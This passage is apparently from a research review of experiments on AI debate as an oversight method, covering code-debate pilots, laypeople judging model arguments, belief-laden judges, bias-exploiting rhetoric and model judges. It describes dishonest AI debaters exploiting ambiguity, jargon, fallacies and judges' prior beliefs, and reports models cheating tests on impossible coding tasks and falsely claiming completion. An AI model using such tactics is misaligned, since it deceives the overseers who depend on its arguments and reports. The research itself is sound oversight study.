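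A later project at New York University tried to combine a real expertise gap with AI debaters. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which people who could not program judged questions about code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. Nothing was hidden from the judge, who could also use a search engine.

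Each pilot had the same five judges, recruited from the workers in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Every judge judged two debates and two consultancies.

| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters and consultant | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | HumanEval (easier) | APPS, "interview" level (harder) |
| Correct verdicts in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
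| Average confidence in the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average confidence in the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |

With ten sessions per cell, the differences between debate and consultancy mean very little. The judges' written comments on their decisions are more useful. In the first pilot, one judge had worked through the calculation, so the expertise gap on that question was hardly there. Another judge questioned a consultant who claimed that a function counting sentences that begin with "I" would return 1 for the text "Hello world". The consultant defended the claim by appealing to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic. In the second pilot, a consultant insisted that 14 is less than 5.

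The researchers tried hard to make the dishonest debater more persuasive. For the second pilot, they recorded what the code did at each step, had a separate copy of Claude alter the record to support the wrong answer, and gave the altered record to the dishonest debater. This made little difference. Claude also refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to defending the correct answer. It refused less often on harder questions, but the honest debater made more mistakes on them. The team found no difficulty level at which the honest debater was competent and the dishonest debater was persuasive, and they dropped the project in that form.

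The honest side's competence matters as much as the liar's persuasiveness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, with model judges on code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

### What a lone liar can reveal about an experiment

The *Postmortem* does not count these results against debate, and its reasoning applies to other experiments as well. Debate is supposed to protect a judge from an expert who would otherwise deceive her. If a dishonest consultant can't fool the judge even with no opponent to contradict him, the experiment has no deception for debate to prevent. Before comparing debate with anything else, experimenters should therefore check that judges do badly in consultancy when the consultant lies.

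Overall consultancy accuracy is a crude measure of this because it mixes honest and dishonest consultants. The average confidences in the *Postmortem* make it possible to separate the two. In the second pilot, judges' average confidence in the correct answer was 65.6% when the consultant was honest, 87.5% when the consultant was dishonest, and 70% overall. These figures fit only if two of the ten consultants were dishonest. Two probabilities can average 87.5% only if both are at least 75%, so neither dishonest consultant fooled the judge, and the single wrong verdict came from a session with an *honest* consultant. The same arithmetic gives five dishonest consultants in the first pilot, all of whom also failed, for a total of seven failures in seven attempts. Human consultants fooled the NYU judges 40% of the time, and consultants with that success rate would fail seven times in a row only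 about 3% of the time. But seven failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to about 35%, so the pilots suggest that these models were poor liars but don't establish how poor.

The check can reveal that an experiment is too easy, but passing it is weaker evidence that the experiment is hard enough. Human consultants passed it easily with short stories, so a judge who is easy to deceive may only lack the text, not expertise. Low overall accuracy can also come from judges distrusting honest consultants, as they did in the second coding pilot, rather than being fooled by dishonest ones. More importantly, deceiving a judge when nobody objects is a different skill from deceiving her while an expert objects. Obfuscated arguments are designed to defeat an opponent, which a consultant doesn't have. A liar who does well in consultancy may therefore still be a weak adversary in a debate,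 and the check would not detect this.

The *Postmortem* suggests using models trained to deceive, or models without the usual training against lying. Newer models may make this easier. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. But a false report of success is much easier to produce than a lie that survives several rounds of questions.

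### Laypeople on law, medicine and new technology

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 laypeople four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, chatted with a language model, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and the researchers chose the questions so that it was right on three of each participant's four questions. Before the chat, half of the participants also read a model-written argument for each answer.

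Participants were right 55% of the time alone. After chatting with the model, those who had seen the two arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and the arguments did not improve accuracy overall by a statistically significant amount. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%. The arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. There were 192 such cases across both groups, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them, or 38%. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

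Neither argument responded to the other, so this was not a full debate. But trusting a model that is usually right is a harder baseline to beat than a consultant who lies half the time, and the judges did not beat it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had outperformed the model they were chatting with on exam questions. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the participants' success may have come from a simple strategy of answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy works only when people can answer some questions that the model gets wrong, so it would fail with a system that correctly answers every question its overseers can.

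The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 non-experts judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 served as debater and consultant, and there was no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, still far below the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted. Accuracy did not improve with a single consultant, and those judges ended up at about 49%. Anyone could look up some of the claims, such as whether supersonic airliners ever existed, so the judges may have lacked facts more than the ability to follow an expert's reasoning.

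### Questions without an answer key

The OpenAI team needed puzzles with clear answers that the debaters could explain. One about slinkies caused problems because videos showed what the toy does, but the team couldn't find anyone who could explain why. Others caused problems when someone preparing the dishonest side found a reasonable case for a different answer. Avoiding such questions makes sense in an experiment, but overseers will most need help with questions like these.

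Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Giving the model real power and waiting to find out would be unsafe, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests prove. A debate could break this judgement into smaller ones, but experts would also disagree about some of those. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking the task down is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often that is true.

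Combining the parts is also difficult. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is not scheming, and each would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would all miss the scheming if that theory were wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%. Nora could check each study, find nothing wrong, and still be far too confident. An honest debater could point out the shared theory, but she would then have to decide how much the studies overlap, which is another question with no known answer to check against. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols, including debate, do not handle such correlations satisfactorily.

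They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not. An AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model being evaluated that it is in a test. Human reviewers may miss such mistakes because they have no experience of them, and training on human approval will tend to preserve the ones they miss. Experiments with human debaters contain only human mistakes, so they can't show how judges would handle mistakes that only an AI would make.

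Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes whose answers researchers know. One is tasks that experts can judge and laypeople can't, like those in the physics and coding experiments. Using them takes a lot of expert time, particularly if researchers want to know whether a judge rejected a wrong answer for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, contains solutions to difficult problems in which experts have checked the reasoning and marked the errors. Some of its arguments are right that a program is faulty but wrong about the fault, and an experiment that counted only verdicts would score them as successes. Even after this work, the experts considered only 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 Lojban items reliable enough to use.

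An answer key written by experts contains any mistake the experts share. Most physicists of the 19th century believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, so under an answer key from 1880, a debater who denied this would have counted as the dishonest one. The other substitute that Bowkis and colleagues propose is finished research whose results are too recent for the AI system to have seen in training. This gives later work a chance to correct such mistakes, but it limits experimenters to questions that researchers have settled.

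## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and biases

Judges in the story debates began with no opinion about the answer. Starting near 50% makes it easy to measure how much the debaters help, but it leaves out errors caused by beliefs a judge already holds. Suppose a debate gives a judge evidence that favours the true answer by four to one. If she starts out 50% confident in the true answer, she ends at 80% and picks the right side. If she starts out 90% sure of the false answer, the same evidence raises her confidence in the true answer to only about 31%, so she picks the wrong side despite weighing the evidence correctly. If she also gives unwelcome evidence half its proper weight, treating four to one as two to one, her confidence in the true answer reaches only about 18%.

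Khan and colleagues attributed only 3% of wrong verdicts in consultancies and 5% in debates to judges' mistaken intuitions or prior beliefs. Low figures are to be expected, because few people have convictions about a story they haven't read. Overseers of real AI systems, however, will have convictions about medicine, politics and the systems themselves. More recent experiments have therefore recruited judges with opinions, or had debaters exploit known weaknesses in human judgement.

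### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited American judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, on questions such as where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease after two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, or after a single GPT-4o consultant argued for one side, which could be the false one.

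Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Mainstream judges did 15.2 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy, and sceptical judges did 4.7 points better. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, and debate's overall advantage across the two topics was 4 to 10 points.

Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate after a debate, although these figures might suggest that debate works well only for people whose beliefs are correct. A mainstream judge's odds of being right were 1.10 times a sceptic's (95% interval 0.71 to 1.71). The groups differed more in consultancy, where mainstream judges did worse than sceptics. Their odds of being right were 0.70 times as high, though the interval (0.42 to 1.10) includes no difference. Mainstream judges apparently gained more from debate because they had done so badly with a consultant. Rahman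 and colleagues also tested directly whether debate changes the gap between the groups, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The debaters in these sessions knew nothing about the judge, so they couldn't tailor their arguments to her beliefs. Two models' classifications of the arguments showed that debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or play on emotions. The experiment therefore tests whether debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs when the debaters aren't deliberately exploiting them.

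Rahman and colleagues tested tailored arguments on model judges. They told GPT-4o to play a person with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so the information gave dishonest debaters no overall advantage. However, a model playing a sceptic may not make a sceptic's mistakes. In debates, the persona judges gave the same verdict as people 66.1% of the time. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22). GPT-4o without any persona agreed with people slightly more often, at 67.9%, so the personas evidently captured little of what causes particular people's mistakes.

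### Judges who answer before and after

In their 2026 study of 507 non-experts, Carro and colleagues asked most judges to answer the disputed question before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten subjects such as mirror life, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the subject and about half with a false one. Someone with the false belief that supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather than an existing market.

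Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three speeches per side of at most 100 words each. The study produced the following results:

| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, read by members of discussion groups | 52.0% | 63.0% |
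| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. The percentages fit 92 debate judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after, and 80 consultancy judges, of whom 41 were right before and 39 after. With groups of this size, the 95% range for the difference between the final scores runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 points in favour of debate, so the final scores alone can't establish that debate is better.

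Some of the rise may also be due to chance. Guessers average 50% on questions with two possible answers, so a group that guessed badly the first time will tend to score closer to 50% if it guesses again. The other groups all started between 50% and 52%, which suggests that the debate group's low start was partly bad luck. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and guessed again, their expected score would have risen by almost nine points, more than half of the actual gain.

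Members of the discussion groups went from 52.0% to 63.0% accuracy after reading a debate and before talking to each other, a gain that a low start cannot explain. The gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118), but the two results together make it likely that debate helped and that it raised these judges' accuracy to about 60%.

Consultancy was an easy baseline to beat here too, since the consultant defended the false statement half the time. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, picked the true statement about 85% of the time without a debate. Anyone who trusted its answers would have beaten the people who read debates by more than 25 percentage points. Trusting a model this way is useless for oversight because it offers no protection against a deceptive model, but the judges could have learned most of what they didn't know from an ordinary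 assistant.

The results also weakly suggest that debate helps judges with the strongest beliefs least. Those who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, though this could be chance. Confidence *after* the debate was a better guide to accuracy. Among everyone who read a debate, alone or in a discussion group, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

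Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple because its difficulty comes from unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. They wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. They required each debater to argue consistently from a general position, partly to prevent them from exploiting ambiguous language. This rule makes the debates cleaner, but it removes one of the tactics that caused the most trouble in OpenAI's physics debates.

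Carro and colleagues say their results concern average-case rather than worst-case robustness, because the debaters defended fixed statements. The difference matters when judges have false beliefs. Suppose a judge, Nora, has a false belief about one small question in twenty, and a debate corrects her 40% of the time. On randomly chosen questions, these beliefs cause a wrong verdict 3% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to a question on which she has a false belief, she gives the wrong verdict 60% of the time. The debaters in this experiment could not steer the dispute this way, because the researchers chose the statements and did not reveal what the judge believed.

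### Juries of people and juries of models

For the voting results, Carro and colleagues reanalysed existing judgements, combining individual answers into group decisions either by simple majority or by giving more weight to confident judges. If three people who are each right 61% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 66% of the time. Simple voting was right 62.5% of the time and weighted voting 65.3%. But these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 72 groups, so each has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too wide to show whether the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

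Discussing the debate made no clear difference to judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

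With model judges, the researchers could write a true or false belief directly into the instructions. Debate then often made the belief stronger. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false one. Consultancy instead moved both accuracies towards the middle. Some other models were easier to correct, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief. The researchers told the judges both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so the judges may have kept their beliefs partly because they were following the first instruction.

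When the judges had no assigned belief, debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. These judges already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

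The model juries also show that discussion can fail to help when judges have too much in common. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, where the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of identical models. Adding judges made no reliable difference. Since the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

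### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

The way debaters present an argument can also influence a judge who has no prior opinion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused a plausible innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one six-speech debate and chose between the two suspects, and those who chose correctly earned a 50-cent bonus.

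Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias:

- *Anchoring:* the debater rearranges the argument to take advantage of people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first.
- *Overlooked fallacies:* the debater uses bad reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- *Jargon:* the debater uses technical or legal language that adds nothing to the argument.
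- *Verbosity:* the debater makes the argument longer.

They applied every manipulation to both sides of every story, in two versions each, which gave 64 manipulated debates and four plain ones. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would therefore choose the side that used a manipulation.

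The estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that any of them is harmless. The researchers planned for 80 judges per manipulation and would have needed roughly 260 to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift. The verbosity estimate is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, which a sensible judge might take into account.

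Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and a typical attempt to use jargon or a fallacy might have a smaller effect. But training a debater on human verdicts would repeat a similar selection many more times, using people instead of models, and could produce a larger effect.

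The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate. An opponent able to respond could have pointed out the third possibility in a false dilemma or translated needless jargon. Keeping the opponent's speeches fixed isolates the effect of rhetoric well, but it leaves out the rebuttal that is supposed to make debate safe. It also means the experiment doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that rhetoric can influence judgements even when the other side has an opportunity to respond.

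With only four stories, the experiment also can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences in the stories' difficulty. Liu and colleagues never changed the order within a story, so the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Judges were right 63% of the time when the accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second, but the first pair of stories may have been easier. The main result avoids this problem because each manipulation appeared on both sides of every story. Still, the analysis treats the judges as independent and doesn't account for differences between stories or debates, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

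Judges found the culprit only about half the time, which left plenty of room for style to affect the verdict. Style might matter less in a debate where one side can quote a decisive line. Judges who mentioned physical evidence in explaining their decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, but note that the association doesn't prove this would help.

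Only 30% of judges could say which side was biased, and 11% could name the type of bias. Those who identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the manipulation may have protected judges from it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so judges may instead have been quicker to call an argument biased because they had just rejected it.

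### When the judge knows what the model thinks

Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, because they thought it was hard to manipulate through text alone. Recchia and colleagues studied it by telling judges what a model had answered, and the judges knew that the model was usually right.

Their reanalysis of the data from Bowman and colleagues had suggested that many people answered the exam questions they could and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A simpler explanation is that people ask more questions about harder problems, which they are more likely to get wrong. But the story questions showed no such pattern, which fits the first explanation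 because nobody could have known those answers beforehand. Stories are therefore a cleaner test in one respect, since prior knowledge can't inflate the results.

In the preliminary experiment, laypeople who only chatted with a model were right significantly less often than the model. The difference was not significant for those who read an argument for each answer before chatting.

The main experiment gave judges much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, those without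 it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. The participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total and did no better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer.

More worryingly, the participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. It rose less than when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But someone who weighs evidence properly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer, or at worst stay equally confident. Suppose Nora thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and her research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. She should raise her estimate to 81% if she finds no problem and lower it to zero if she finds one. Across many wrong answers, her average confidence should fall from 75% to about 57%.

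The participants' explanations suggest that many went wrong by taking the lack of contradicting evidence as support for GPT-4, even when they had barely understood the subject. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." GPT-4's list of suggested questions didn't fix this. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

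A debate might well have helped these participants, because an opponent could have shown them the contradicting evidence they failed to find. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds, and they say their results reveal little about stronger methods. But they know of no published experiment in which an oversight method with human judges beat an ordinary frontier model that chooses which answer to defend. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues do not qualify, because the researchers assigned the consultant a side.

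Recchia and colleagues also point out that a judge may guess what the model would say. If the question is whether a powerful AI system is safe, everyone knows which answer the system is likely to give. An overseer who has seen it answer thousands of difficult questions correctly may believe it before the debate begins. Commercial pressure to approve the system could also make her more inclined to believe it. Hiding which debater defends the system's own view will not help if she can easily work it out.

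### Which biases an opponent can correct

As in the story debates, missing evidence is the easiest problem for an opponent to fix, which probably explains much of debate's advantage over consultancy on controversial claims too. But supplying evidence won't correct a judge who sees the relevant evidence and misjudges it.

Fallacies and jargon are somewhat harder, because an opponent can point out a bad inference but the judge still has to recognise that the objection is right. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts by a model judge on a logic task and attributed 11 to the judge's logical errors. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't take this into account. Nobody has run the equivalent test with Liu and colleagues' debates. It would only require letting the opponent answer the rewritten speeches.

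Both debaters can exploit some of a judge's biases. If long speeches win votes, an honest debater can write long speeches too, and the two effects may cancel out. The 8.6-point shift in the detective debates need not reduce accuracy if both sides use the same tricks equally well. The shift becomes dangerous when only one side uses them, which could happen if training makes the honest debater reluctant to mislead anyone. Fallacies may also be more useful to a liar, since an honest debater can often support its conclusion with a valid argument instead. Even when the effects cancel out, the judge has to read two padded speeches and may miss the most important sentence.

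A false belief about the subject is different because it favours one side of a given question. If Nora is convinced that vaccines don't work, the debater who agrees with her has an advantage that the other can't copy. The honest debater's only option is to present evidence strong enough to change her mind. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this sometimes works with people, at least for beliefs about obscure technologies that they have little reason to care about. Rahman and colleagues' sceptics probably cared more, and their gain over consultancy was smaller, which is weaker evidence that this approach works for them.

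Other false beliefs may never come up in a debate, because a debater will expose one only if it expects to benefit. Suppose Nora, the judge, completely trusts a company's activity logs, and two AI systems are arguing about whether one of them broke a rule. If both can find entries that support their case, neither gains by telling her that the logs are incomplete, since that would weaken its own evidence and might annoy her.

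### Biases that nobody has listed

Liu and colleagues chose four biases from the research literature that each appeared in at least two sources and that a writer could trigger through text. This is a sensible starting point, but a trained AI debater would have no reason to limit itself to biases that psychologists have named. It would repeat whatever had won before, even if no one could explain why it worked.

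It could also exploit effects too small for an experiment to detect. By the same calculation as before, researchers would need about 4,900 judges to have a good chance of detecting a two-point shift. Ten such shifts, if they added up, would move a verdict by about 20 points, more than twice the pooled effect in the detective debates. A system trained on hundreds of thousands of verdicts could learn all ten, even though a psychologist who tested each one on a few hundred people would probably find nothing. Some might work only on one judge, on technical questions, or in combination.

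In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) call the cognitive and social properties of the human judgements used to train AI "strikingly under-examined". They propose a research programme on five weak points in human supervision: biased and context-dependent judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise. The experiments in this section all concern the first or the last.

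In its research agenda, UK AISI asks more specific questions, including whether training signals improve when researchers give more weight to confident judges, pool several judges' answers, let judges discuss a case, or give them more time. In early results, Carro and colleagues found a possible benefit from confidence weighting and none from discussion among people. UK AISI also notes that non-experts can use surface features, such as tone or apparent confidence, to judge whether a human expert is trustworthy, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Even if such signals are informative today, a debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to learn to imitate them.

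UK AISI also asks how much small changes to the input affect the outcome of an oversight method. Liu and colleagues' design comes close to testing this, because most of their manipulations changed the wording or order of an argument but not the underlying evidence. Such a test needs no answer key, so researchers could also use it on disputes like the one about Nora's proof. They could have another system rewrite each side's argument in many ways, show the rewrites to different judges, and look for versions that change the verdict. If the rewriting system learned from the results, it might find biases that nobody has identified yet.

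## Language models in place of human judges

Searching for biases that psychologists haven't named takes thousands of verdicts, which are slow to collect from people. Kenton and colleagues used language models for every role in one study and made about 5 million model calls.

Researchers also have more control when the judge is a model. They can choose one that is slightly or much weaker than the debaters, then test it on the same question with a debate, with a consultant and with no help. Unlike a person, a model can judge the question each time without remembering the earlier attempts.

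This convenience depends on substituting a model for a person, and the gap between a weak and a strong model for the gap between people and a superhuman system. Either substitution can fail without the other. A small model might accept a fallacy that Nora would notice. Even a model that judged exactly as Nora does would face debaters only somewhat more capable than itself.

### Nine tasks instead of one

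Most earlier debates between models used QuALITY. To find out whether the results depended on that choice, Kenton and colleagues assembled nine tasks in three families, with two possible answers per question and 128 questions per task:

- *Extractive tasks* hide a text from the judge. They used QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles), and GPQA (very hard science questions), with an expert's explanation of the answer as the hidden text.
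- *Closed tasks* hide nothing. They cover exam questions from MMLU, school mathematics, artificial logic problems, common misconceptions, and GPQA again, this time without the explanation.
- The *multimodal task* has college-level questions about images that everyone can see.

Using GPQA twice is a clever choice, because it puts an information asymmetry and an expertise gap side by side on the same questions.

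Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued both sides for three rounds, picking the most persuasive of four drafts each time. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the only judge that could read images. The researchers had the consultant argue for each answer in turn.

| Task family | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
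|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Debate better | Debate better, except with Gemma 7B, where it made no difference |
| Closed | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Multimodal | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

The multimodal advantage over consultancy is uncertain, since Kenton and colleagues call it significant in their main text but not in an appendix. On the closed tasks, they consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Only one of the two most informative judges gave a positive result, and its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for testing four judges. The study could also have missed a small benefit, because with 640 closed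 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it read the text itself, so debate only partly made up for not having the text. Kenton and colleagues also point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments. This supports the suspicion that much of debate's success with stories comes from the passages debaters quote.

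In six of the 12 wrong verdicts examined on the misconception questions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Nobody had trained the debating models to use this tactic, which the dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates had also relied on.

Valentine had hoped that someone would test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy outside QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues did so with five debaters of varying strength. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts on the extractive tasks, but on the closed tasks the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Choosing the best of four drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but did not make the verdicts significantly more accurate. The researchers consider this a mildly bad sign for training.

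### When the model chooses its side

An assistant in ordinary use defends its own answer. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues selected, from their existing sessions, those in which the consultant was assigned the answer the model gave when asked directly. For debates, they identified the debater assigned that answer. The model's direct answer was correct on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of multimodal questions.

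Judges working with a consultant tended to accept the model's choice, right or wrong. When an opponent was also present, they were somewhat less accurate if the model had chosen correctly but much more accurate if it had chosen incorrectly. Consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on extractive tasks because the model was usually right.

Suppose a model is right on 88 of 100 questions. A judge who always believes it scores 88% and catches none of the 12 errors. Another judge, who reads debates, accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. She scores only 82% but catches about seven errors. If the model later gives wrong answers half the time, the first judge's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's to 72.5%. Overseers need the second judge, even though the first is more accurate with today's model.

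### A critic whose claims the judge checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tests a form of debate in which neither debater has to lie. A proposer model writes a solution and argues for it. A critic model decides whether it agrees and argues accordingly. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a consultancy with the same proposer and no critic, so any advantage for debate can't come from comparing it with a consultant that has to defend a wrong answer.

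The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80% but its macro-F1 is 44%.

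| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
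| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones. The first figure in the table depends partly on the wording of the judge's instruction, since a simpler version halved the gain to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions for a gain. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked something out for themselves. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking and summarized what each side had said.

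Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more or whether a broader difference in ability explains both. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they treat the explanation as a hypothesis. They ruled out one alternative on the programming problems, where a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate in the pairing that had improved.

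Where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability, which is safe only if the critic is honest or the judge can catch it lying. These critics had no reason to lie. Their claims were also fairly easy to check, because a critic can name an input that makes a program fail and the judge can trace what happens.

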